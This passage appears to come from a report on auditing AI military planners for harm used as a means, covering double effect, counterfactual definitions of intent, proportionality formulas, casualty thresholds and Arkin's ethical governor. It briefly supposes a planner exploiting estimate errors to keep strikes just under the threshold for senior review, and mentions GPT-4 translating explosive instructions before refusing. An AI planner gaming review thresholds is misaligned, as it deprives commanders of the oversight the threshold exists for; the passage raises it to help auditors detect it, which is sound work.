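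Their definition of a means for planners relies on the order of the steps. Lindner and colleagues quote it in their workshop paper: effect A is a means to effect B if A is a precondition of some action that comes before the action producing B. Checking this takes only one pass through the plan, but Lindner and colleagues show that it gives false positives. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Bob's wish for tea is a precondition for serving him, and the robot serves him before Alice, so the definition counts his wish as a means to Alice's having tea. But Alice would still get her tea if Bob's wish were deleted, so his wish isn't a means to it.

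The definition could also fail to cover plan B. No step of the plan has the residents' suffering as a precondition, because the garrison reacts to that suffering on its own. An auditor could still use the order of steps as a quick first check, but shouldn't clear a plan on that basis.

Two other groups, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) and Pereira and Saptawijaya (2017), encoded double effect in logic programs, which derive conclusions from stated facts and rules, and applied it to trolley cases. According to Lindner and colleagues, the 2015 version identifies causes from the form of the rules instead of working out what would have happened otherwise. They add that none of this earlier work deals with the number of combinations a long plan may require.

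Later work on Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic has focused partly on automated proof. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) explains that logics for ethics place unusual demands on programs that search for proofs, and sketches an algorithm for part of the task. For a formal military planner, deleting effects is probably more practical, since it needs only the model and a way to run it. The richer logic would be more useful if the auditor also had to represent what a commander knew and intended.

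### Plans with uncertain outcomes

The definition assumes that a plan either reaches its goal or doesn't. A natural extension compares the chance of success with and without the harm. Plan A has a 0.8 chance either way, so the difference is 0. Plan B's chance falls from 0.9 to 0 without the harm if the garrison never leaves while the residents are well, so the difference is 0.9.

The size of the difference matters when a plan works partly through harm. Suppose bombing a depot has a 0.7 chance of driving out a garrison by destroying its supplies, and the deaths nearby raise this to 0.8 by frightening the soldiers. A model that rounds both chances up to certainty would class the deaths as a pure side effect, even though one-eighth of the plan's chance of success depends on them. Someone must decide how much dependence is too much, preferably before seeing the plan.

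An average success rate can also hide a plan's dependence on harm. Suppose that in 20 per cent of simulated runs, the residents' suffering makes the garrison leave when it would have stayed, and in another 20 per cent it makes the garrison stay and fight when it would have left. The overall chance of success is the same with and without the suffering. The auditor should therefore run both versions with the same random draws and count the runs that succeed only with the harm, which make up 20 per cent of the total in this example.

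Published work on this problem seems to be scarce. *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal article on the method, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, whose abstract describes the same aims as the earlier papers and doesn't mention probability. The list also includes HERA, a 2017 software library that applies double effect to single actions and can handle uncertainty about moral values, which is different from uncertainty about what an action will cause. *Strength Factors* (2017) shows how to represent uncertainty in a logic from the same family as the one Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used. None of these is a ready-made test for a plan like B with a 0.9 chance of success.

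### Whether the bomber needs the residents dead

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even the bomber who attacks morale only needs the residents to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, so he could describe their actual deaths as a side effect. This is the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that calling them side effects seems absurd, but it is hard to say how close they have to be.

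Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, replies that something has to make the residents look dead, and this bomber does it by killing them. The deaths cause the appearance, which causes the surrender. The means test also counts the deaths as a means if the model contains this chain, because deleting the deaths removes the appearance as well. If the modeller lists "dead" and "look dead" as separate effects of the bomb, deleting the deaths leaves the appearance in place, and the plan passes.

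The footbridge model avoids this problem only because "dead on track" combines the man's death with his position. His body would stop the tram whether or not he died. If the model stored the two facts separately, deleting his death would leave him on the track, the five would still survive, and the rule against instrumental harm would permit the push. An auditor should look for pairs of effects like these and ask whether one could really happen without the other.

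Delaney also discusses a harder case by Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The enemy will surrender if the screens show explosions, so the attacker bombs small civilian targets. The deaths don't help cause the surrender, because the screens would show the same thing if everyone had survived. The attack therefore passes the means test even with an accurate model.

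One response, which Gilbert Harman suggested to Delaney, is a special rule that treats someone as intending people's deaths if he acts to make them appear dead and foresees that this will kill them. Delaney rejects the rule because it changes the meaning of intention to get the desired verdict. An auditor has less reason to object, since an audit is meant to find dangerous plans, not to analyse the word "intend". But the rule must be set before anyone sees the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. An auditor who writes the model after seeing the plan could make the same mistake.

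Delaney prefers an idea he takes from Philippa Foot, that a rational person can't intend to explode a nuclear weapon over people without also intending to kill them, because the two are too close. He admits that closeness is vague. Under this idea, the means test would delete the explosion and the deaths together. The enemy then wouldn't surrender, so the attack would fail the test.

The difficulty is deciding which effects to combine. If the auditor combined the destruction of the depot with the deaths next door, plan A would fail too, even though its deaths do nothing to make the garrison leave. The auditor can't combine two effects just because one is certain to accompany the other, since philosophers usually assume that the factory bomber can't avoid killing civilians either. Bennett later suggested combining two effects when people can't imagine a way to separate them. We can imagine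 a bomb accurate enough to destroy a depot and spare the neighbours, but not a way to blow people to pieces and leave them alive. Bennett's rule is probably the most practical one for an auditor, although Delaney finds it hard to apply to new cases.

Warren Quinn proposed a different distinction, based on whether the plan deliberately involves people in something that serves its purpose and contributes to the harm they suffer. The harm itself needn't be useful. An auditor can adapt this into a second test by removing the people from the model instead of the harm. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, it was using those people.

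The difference shows in one of Delaney's examples, where a pilot finds a hidden weapons cache by aiming at the body heat of civilians known to be near it. The attack would work even if the civilians survived, so it passes the means test, but it wouldn't work if they weren't there. The table compares the tests on this and other cases. A plan fails a test if it no longer reaches its goal after the deletion.

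| Plan | Delete the harm | Remove the people |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (depot) | Passes | Passes |
| Plan B (water) | Fails | Fails |
| Aim at civilians' body heat to hit a weapons cache | Passes | Fails |
| Shell a crowd that is blocking a road | Fails, if the model says the road clears because people die | Passes |
| Bomb civilian targets that the enemy sees on screens | Passes | Passes |

Running both tests is therefore safer than running either one. The crowd case passes the second test because the road would have been clear if nobody had been there. Attacks like Johnston's pass both, but a simple check of the targets would catch them, because the law forbids directing an attack at civilians whatever its purpose.

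Quinn thinks using people in this way can be justified, but only by a larger benefit than a harmful side effect would need. The second test can also flag acceptable plans, such as risky surgery or a rescue in which someone throws a child from a burning building. An auditor should therefore examine plans that fail only the second test, and automatically reject only those that fail the first.

### Whether intention matters at all

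Some philosophers reject the doctrine because they think a person's intentions can't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Delaney describes two doctors who give the same dose of morphine to dying patients. One wants to relieve pain and foresees that the drug will hasten death, while the other enjoys watching people die. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that the second doctor is a worse person but that the act is equally permissible in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to T. M. Scanlon and David McCarthy, who think intentions matter when we judge how someone reasoned, not whether the act was permissible.

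This objection is less damaging to the means test than to the traditional doctrine, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If both doctors aimed to relieve pain, the test would give them the same result. If the second doctor aimed to kill the patient, their goals would differ, and the third condition of double effect would apply to that difference.

Delaney discusses a reformulation of the doctrine that works in much the same way. An act is permissible if some sufficiently worthy aim would justify it without requiring anyone to intend something wrong as a means. Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions plant whose destruction would be enough to end the war, but also hopes that the deaths nearby will demoralise the enemy. Under the reformulation, the bombing may be permissible because another pilot could do it just to destroy the plant. The bombing also passes the means test, since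 the war would end without the deaths. Bennett thinks the traditional doctrine would condemn the pilot who hopes for this effect. The plan is the same for both pilots, so an auditor would have to look at his orders and messages to catch him.

Someone who believes that only outcomes matter could object that a plan's structure is no more relevant than the motives behind it, since plan B is expected to kill fewer people than plan A. The law doesn't accept that argument for plan B, but the test also has a practical use that doesn't depend on the doctrine. When the harm is a side effect, a commander can protect people from it and still reach the goal, but a plan that needs the harm gives the commander a reason to turn back the water tankers.

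## Inferring intent when there is no written plan

The means test needs an explicit plan whose steps can be replayed, and a learned policy doesn't have one. If the policy orders a strike on the town's pumping station, the order looks the same whether the strike is meant to leave residents thirsty or to kill a mortar team on the roof. The auditor has to infer from the policy's behaviour whether harming the residents was a means to its goal or a side effect.

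Inferring intent without a written plan requires a measurable definition of intention that applies to software. Researchers haven't settled on one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats finding precise, measurable definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem for mathematicians. In the meantime, an auditor can use several partial definitions.

### Intention as the reason for an action

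*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an intended outcome as one that gives the agent its reason for acting. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still have lit the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

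The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, which is a causal model with a decision variable and one or more utility variables whose total the agent tries to maximise. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′ instead. It intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed at the values π would have given it,

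and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The model's random factors also matter. One complete draw of them is a setting, and the definition fixes the outcomes only in as many settings as the inequality needs.

The table applies this to the town example for a policy that maximises the chance of success minus cost. The alternative, doing nothing, scores 0 because the garrison stays.

| Plan the policy follows | Its score | Outcome guaranteed | Score of doing nothing with that outcome guaranteed | Intended? |
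|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (depot) | 0.8 | The depot is destroyed | 0.8 | Yes |
| A (depot) | 0.8 | The neighbours die | 0 | No |
| B (water) | 0.9 | The residents suffer | 0.9 | Yes |

The residents' suffering under plan B is an instrumental goal, an outcome the agent pursues only because it leads to something else. The definition includes such outcomes as intended, so it gives the same result as the means test for each plan.

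An agent may also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose we compare plan B with encirclement rather than with doing nothing, and assume that encirclement adds nothing to the chance of success once the residents are suffering. Guaranteeing the suffering raises encirclement's score only to 0.8, because encirclement still costs 0.1. Guaranteeing a cost of zero as well raises the score to 0.9. Neither guarantee is enough without the other, so under the definition the agent intends both the suffering and the saving.

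Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend this killing. Similarly, a policy whose data list a school as a barracks doesn't intend to hit a school. An auditor who applies the definition using an accurate map instead of the policy's own may misjudge what the policy intended.

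Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. An auditor can therefore start with a quick check of whether anything the policy is rewarded for depends, directly or indirectly, on civilian harm. If nothing does, the harm can't be a means. This check will raise many false alarms, though, because a penalty for civilian deaths also creates a path from harm to utility.

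### Testing intention through behaviour

An auditor usually can't read a neural network's beliefs or utility, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs neither. The auditor fixes an outcome in the environment, and if the policy changes in response, that outcome counts as intended. In the town, the auditor could simulate a burst main that has already cut off the residents' water, then see whether the policy still attacks the pumping station.

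The two definitions give the same answer for a system that responds optimally to every possible change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. No real system is likely to meet that standard. Almost anything that adapts can also count as having intentions under the behavioural definition, so the definition is more convincing for systems that pursue goals competently across many situations.

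Ward and colleagues first applied it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On the original levels, both agents would have run to the right and collected the coin, so an observer could not have told them apart.

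They then tried the method on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as expected if "monkey" was an instrumental goal. These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often the method is right.

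In one demonstration of the test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A message telling a military planner that residents already have no water could have a similar effect. The planner might call off the attack because the message drew attention to civilians, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the planner had intended them to suffer.

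*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still uses the definition but applies it to a system's design, where the test is whether the designers built the algorithm as they did in order to cause some outcome. For an AI military planner, applying that test means examining the objective it was given.

### Measuring how far a policy favours harm

Fixing an outcome gives a yes-or-no answer. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead measure how close a policy came to making a harmful event as likely as possible. They use a program that calculates exact probabilities in a model of the environment. For each state it finds the probability of the event under the policy (P), the highest probability any allowed policy could produce (Pmax) and the lowest (Pmin). Then

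scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin,

intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

If a car could have kept the risk of a collision as low as 0.2 or raised it as high as 0.6, and its policy produced a risk of 0.5, the scope of agency is 0.4 and the quotient is 0.75. Over a sequence of states, the method averages the scope and gives more weight to quotients from states where the car had more influence on the outcome.

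In an example from Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because any normal driver would look reckless next to a car that hardly moves. The researchers drew no conclusion unless the scope was at least 0.5. If it was, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

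For the original crash, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18. The car could do little to affect the outcome, so the sequence gave too little evidence either way. The method then generated similar crashes by varying the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. Adding 20 of these counterfactual scenarios raised the average quotient to 0.84 and the average scope to 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

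A comparison of three driving policies shows how the extra scenarios help. The first policy is the one just described, in a separate calculation.

| Driving policy | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

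In the original crash, the three policies were almost impossible to tell apart. The method had still not classified the second policy after 100 scenarios, its limit, and more scenarios would probably not have helped because the policy's quotient had settled near the middle.

The quotient can't separate a means from a side effect, which is a serious weakness for auditing military plans. Suppose bombing the depot has a 0.5 chance of killing a neighbour, and the only alternative is an encirclement that kills nobody. A policy that bombs the depot has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.5. By the thresholds of the traffic case, this is evidence of intent to kill the neighbour, although the death does nothing to make the garrison leave. If the auditor adds an alternative that shells the homes until someone dies, Pmax rises to 1, the quotient falls to 0.5, and the evidence disappears, even though the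 policy under audit hasn't changed.

A high quotient is therefore a reason to investigate further, for instance by fixing the harm and seeing whether the policy changes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method doesn't examine the agent's beliefs. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, and someone has to translate a neural network into a policy for that model before doing the calculation.

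### Direct and indirect intent

Criminal law defines intention more broadly than Ward and colleagues do. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American law to define several kinds of intent. A person directly intends a result if it is their aim or a necessary step towards it. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. The result doesn't have to be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

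Indirect intent, also called oblique intent, covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain. The usual example is an aircraft owner who plants a bomb on his own plane for the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury may find that he intended their deaths if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and he realised this. Under the American Model Penal Code, he acted "knowingly", which is one level below acting "purposely".

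The law includes such side effects because otherwise almost anyone accused of a serious crime could name another aim and call the deaths incidental. Ashton thinks the category is especially important for algorithms, which seem more likely to cause harm while single-mindedly pursuing another goal than to aim at harm.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tested two earlier formal definitions on the aircraft case and found that neither counted the passengers' deaths as intended. The definition of Ward and colleagues wouldn't either, since it covers only direct intent. Under Ashton's addition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold close to 1, either given the action alone or given that the action also achieves its aim. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the probability of the deaths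 given the action alone is only 1.5 per cent. But if the owner gets his insurance money, the passengers are almost certainly dead, so the definition still counts their deaths as obliquely intended.

In the version of plan A where the attack kills ten people with probability 0.4 and otherwise nobody, suppose the deaths occur only if the depot explodes, which has probability 0.8. The chance of deaths given success is then 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, well short of virtual certainty. If the nearby homes were always full and the blast always reached them, that chance would be 1 and the deaths would be obliquely intended, although plan A would still pass the means test.

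A finding of indirect intent would not make plan A unlawful, because the proportionality rule covers foreseen deaths too. The auditor should report this finding separately from harm as a means. It is still useful to a commander, who can't later describe nearly certain deaths as an accident.

Legal intent depends on what the accused foresaw, but some learned policies choose actions without predicting their results. An auditor can use the simulator's estimate of those results instead, but this shows what the policy's operators could have foreseen, which is closer to a test for negligence.

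The other difficulty is that the law treats failed attempts as intended, while a strict reading of Ward and colleagues' definition can exclude them. In one setting out of ten, plan B makes the residents suffer but the garrison stays anyway. Holding the suffering fixed in that setting gains nothing, so the strict reading doesn't count it as intended. The auditor should therefore ask whether the policy intends harm in any setting, not only in the run under investigation.

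### A policy that attacks when harm helps

Suppose an auditor runs a learned policy 200 times in a simulated town. In half the runs, the garrison's commander will leave if the residents run out of water. In the other half, he has orders to stay whatever happens in the town. The policy receives an intelligence report about his orders, and everything else is the same. It attacks the pumping station in 40 of the 100 runs where harming the residents would help and in 3 of the 100 where it wouldn't.

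The difference is 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 27 to 47. If the policy attacked equally often in both conditions, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. The auditor can conclude that the attacks depend on the commander's orders. This fits a policy that used the residents' thirst as a means, because a policy that attacked for some unrelated reason would attack about as often in both conditions.

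Other explanations remain. The garrison may drink from the same pumping station, and if so, the orders to stay would also keep it from leaving when it got thirsty. The policy may also be responding to a phrase in the report. Further runs can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the runs where the policy attacked 40 times | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy uses the residents' thirst | Tankers supply the residents, and the policy knows this | Attacks fall towards 3 |
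| The policy uses the garrison's own thirst | The same | Attacks stay near 40 |
| The policy responds to the report's wording | The report has the same meaning in different words | Attacks change |

Even if attacks fall when the water tankers arrive, the policy may not represent thirst at all. It may have learned during training that attacking waterworks tends to be rewarded in situations like this one. The difference hardly matters for safety, since the policy will attack either way.

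The policy may have found another way to succeed in the 60 runs without an attack, so those runs aren't evidence of restraint. The auditor should also examine each of the three attacks in the other condition, since they may be random errors or may show that the harm has another use.

Equal numbers would be harder to interpret. If the policy attacked 40 times in both conditions, the harm might be a side effect. But the policy might also have learned to attack waterworks because thirst usually worked in training, and be unable to use a report that it won't work this time. The first CoinRun agent behaved similarly when it ran past the coin. A clear difference between the conditions is therefore stronger evidence that the policy uses harm as a means than equal numbers are that it doesn't.

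Inferring intent is difficult because actions depend on both goals and beliefs, and an auditor may know neither. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that several sets of beliefs can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which one a system has. A policy that attacks a pumping station may want residents to suffer, or it may falsely believe that the building is a command post. If its inputs correctly labelled the building, a false belief is less likely to explain the attack.

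### Situations unlike those the auditor observed

The 200 runs show how the policy behaves in one simulated town, but the commander wants to know what it will do in a real one. Bellot and colleagues study how far observed behaviour can predict a system's choices in other environments. As in their work on bounding harm, they make the generous assumptions that the system's utility is known and that its internal model is accurate for the environment where people observed it.

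Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two internal models that fit every observation equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The system would choose a different treatment under each model, and nothing in its past behaviour reveals which model it has.

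If an observer knows exactly what has changed in a new environment, a system's past behaviour can sometimes rule out some of the choices it might make there. Observing the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the system learns of a change that the observer can't specify, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. War is usually closer to this second case. An auditor may know that the next town's residents and garrison will behave differently from the simulated ones, but not how.

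Behaviour also can't show whether a decision is fair according to the system's own model, in a common sense of fairness where changing a person's group would not change the expected result. Any behaviour is compatible with no difference in that result and with a large one. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a policy's strikes alone whether, according to its model, a strike on a district would have been worth as much if the residents had belonged to another ethnic group.

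Weaker assumptions make prediction harder still. In the medical example, under the original assumptions, the second treatment could be worse than the first by up to 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. If the system's internal probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1, this maximum rises to about 0.55. If the system pursues a proxy that agrees with the known utility in at least 90 per cent of successful cases, the maximum rises to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the known utility, it reaches 1, and the observations no longer help.

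Methods that infer goals from behaviour often assume that a system acts optimally or, more weakly, that it departs from the optimum in a simple random way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers either assumption unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It assesses the agents' behaviour against both their internal beliefs and the true state of the world.

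These limits apply when the auditor has only behaviour to go on, but other information may be available. Bellot and colleagues show, in another version of the medical example, that knowing which variables share hidden causes narrows the range of possible choices. They argue that to make systems predictable, people will have to design or infer the internal models that guide them. A buyer could therefore ask for a planner with an explicit model, so that the auditor could use the means test again. If only a learned policy is available, the auditor should list the kinds of town, garrison and civilian behaviour that the runs covered, so that a commander can tell when the policy is operating outside them.

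## Encoding proportionality for harm that is a side effect

A plan that harms civilians only as a side effect can still kill too many of them. The legal limit is the proportionality rule, which requires that the expected harm not be excessive. Researchers and armed forces have written several versions of this rule that software or staff can apply step by step, and the same plan can pass one version and fail another.

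The proportionality rule covers only incidental harm, so the auditor should apply any of these encodings only after checking distinction and running the means test. Suppose a planner divides expected deaths by the chance of success. Plan A (depot) gets 4 / 0.8, or 5, and plan B (water) gets 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. Plan B's lower score makes it look more proportionate, even though it has already been ruled out for failing the means test.

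The ICRC points out that even proportionate incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it.

### Why no formula defines "excessive"

Lives and military advantage have no common unit. Plan A's ratio is 5 only because the garrison's departure has a score of 1 in the town example. If the designers scored it as 100, the ratio would be 0.05, although nothing in the town would have changed.

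The harm has no agreed unit either. The rule covers injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths (Gillard, 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*), so plan A's four deaths are only part of what a commander has to weigh. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must count for more than the same harm to an adult. If a child's death counted double and two of the four people killed were children, plan A's harm would be 6.

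Commanders judge proportionality before the attack, using what they expect at the time. If a bus unexpectedly stops beside the depot and thirty passengers die, their deaths don't make the decision unlawful. A reckless strike is still unlawful if the neighbours happen to be out. The auditor therefore needs a saved copy of the estimates and intelligence that the planner used, with the time of each.

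Reasonable commanders can also disagree about proportionality. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, imagine the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. One commander might attack and another might not, and the law accepts either decision as long as it is reasonable. A formula with a single cut-off doesn't allow for this range of acceptable judgements. An auditor could ask several commanders where they would put the cut-off, then report whether a plan meets all, some or none of their cut-offs.

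### Casualty thresholds

A casualty threshold requires only an estimate of civilian deaths. The American version was the non-combatant casualty value. According to Adams (2017), it set the most possible civilian and non-combatant casualties that a decision-maker could accept for each strike on their own authority.

Drinkall takes two historical values from Gregory McNeal, a law professor who pieced them together in 2014 from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with a value of 30 counted as high in collateral damage and went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, strikes in urban areas with a value of 35 reportedly needed outside approval, up to the Secretary of Defense. Numerical values came into wider use in the later campaign in Iraq and Syria, according to Defense Daily, but the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine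 in 2018.

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the Israeli army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. His sources were Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed the report, saying that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each target, and that it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive.

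An approval threshold determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike to destroy one lorry would probably be unlawful if it was expected to kill 29 civilians, even under a threshold of 30. A strike expected to kill 40 might be lawful if it prevented a much larger attack, but someone senior would have to decide. It is therefore a mistake to design a planner that treats every plan below the threshold as permitted.

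The result also depends on whose deaths are counted. Adams argues that wounded fighters don't qualify as non-combatants and that the law doesn't protect them from incidental harm. If six wounded soldiers lay in a clinic beside the depot and the blast would kill them too, plan A's toll would be 4 on his view and 10 for a staff that included the soldiers.

An auditor can check whether a planner is working around the threshold for senior review by looking at the estimated deaths for many plans. If many have estimates of 28 or 29 deaths and hardly any have 31 or 32, the planner may be exploiting errors in the estimates to avoid review.

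A threshold also requires enough time to make an estimate. McNeal, in *Guest Post*, writes that since at least June 2009 all air-to-ground operations in Afghanistan had been pre-planned, except when troops needed emergency support or a pilot acted in self-defence. A planner that proposes strikes within seconds would leave more of them, like those exceptions, with little time for an estimate.

### A checklist for staff

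In November 2009 the US Joint Staff prepared briefing slides that reduce the estimation of collateral damage to five questions. Manes (2010), in *Declaration of Jonathan Manes*, filed them in an American court case about targeted killing. In plainer words, the questions are:

1. Can I positively identify the object I want to attack?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental concerns within range of the weapon's effects?
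3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians and non-combatants do I think the attack will injure or kill?
5. Is that excessive compared with the expected advantage, and do I need to refer the decision upwards?

Software can help with the first four questions, and an auditor can check the answers against the planner's data. The fifth restates the legal rule but gives no method for applying it, so the answer depends on who gives it. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because a person still makes the judgement, and the search for less harmful methods comes before anyone weighs the deaths.

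The slides also list what the estimate leaves out: weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, changes of tactics, and unknown people or property passing through the area. Most of these can add civilian deaths. An auditor should therefore treat an answer of four deaths as an estimate for a strike that goes as planned.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early system that combines legal prohibitions with a proportionality check. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

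1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It turns the available information into logical statements, such as that the target is inside an approved zone or near a medical building.
3. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them.
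4. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack. Without one, it blocks the attack even if nothing prohibits it.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would neutralise the target with the least damage, rejecting positions that would break a prohibition.
6. It checks the remaining damage against a table. If the damage is too high, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

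The governor also reports which constraint stopped an attack, so that a person or planner can look for another option.

The table in the last step has five levels of military necessity. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 permits low damage, levels 3 and 4 permit medium damage, and level 5 permits high damage with no upper limit. Arkin and colleagues made up these values for the demonstration. Because the table only ranks damage and necessity, no one has to specify how much military advantage justifies each death. But someone has to decide how many deaths count as "medium", and a single extra death at the boundary can change the result.

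In one simulated test, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a prohibition covered cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor calculated a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the mission allowed limited collateral damage. The prototype followed its rules in both tests, but its designers chose the cases, so the results don't establish that the rules give lawful results in other cases.

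The search in steps 5 and 6 stops at the first weapon with acceptable damage, without checking whether a less effective one would do much less damage. Suppose a large bomb has a 0.8 chance of destroying the depot and kills four people, while a smaller one has a 0.78 chance and kills one. If the table permits four deaths, the governor chooses the large bomb. An auditor should look for this flaw in other systems.

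### The models of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

The first of two related models is a ratio. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write incidental harm as IH and military advantage as MA, and call an attack proportionate if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where p is the highest acceptable amount of harm per unit of advantage. If MA is positive, this is the same as requiring MA − IH / p to be at least zero. The ratio therefore puts a price on deaths, just as the weight λ does in an objective, with λ = 1 / p, and it sets no absolute limit.

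Their 2023 model replaces these two quantities with values, which are scores for how well an outcome serves a general aim. One value stands for military advantage and another for civilians' lives, health and property. More specific values, such as ground gained, can feed into the general ones. The commander's goals become minimum scores.

The model first lists the available attacks and removes those aimed at unlawful targets. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack, scores each result on every value and averages the scores, weighted by probability. Separate modules then check each attack for proportionality, minimum harm, the least harmful choice among similar targets, and compliance with weapons treaties and the commander's goals. Attacks that pass every test go on a final list, ranked from greatest to least military advantage.

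Zurek and colleagues use machine learning for prediction and scoring but write the legal tests as explicit rules, so a person can see which test an attack failed. Each score can come from a formula or a system trained on outcomes rated by people. An auditor could therefore recheck the reasoning exactly, but would have to test the scores like any other prediction.

The printed proportionality formula appears to contain an error. It passes an attack if the score for military advantage is at most p times the score for civilians. Since the civilian score rises as harm falls, a passing attack could fail if its advantage increased and its harm stayed the same. The earlier ratio doesn't have this problem. An auditor can catch such errors by raising a plan's advantage while holding its harm fixed, and checking that the plan never goes from passing to failing.

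### Five verdicts on plan A

The next table applies one plausible setting of each method to plan A, assuming for now that the attack kills exactly four people. Military advantage is the chance of success minus cost. The value-based model doesn't fix a scale, so the table uses 1 / (1 + deaths) as its civilian score. The result shown for that model is from its minimum-harm test, which favours the plan with the highest product of the two scores.

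| Method | Setting | Result for plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | Senior approval above 30 deaths | The local commander may decide |
| Checklist | A night attack might spare the neighbours | Staff must examine that option first |
| Ordered table | Necessity level 2; four deaths count as medium damage | Forbidden |
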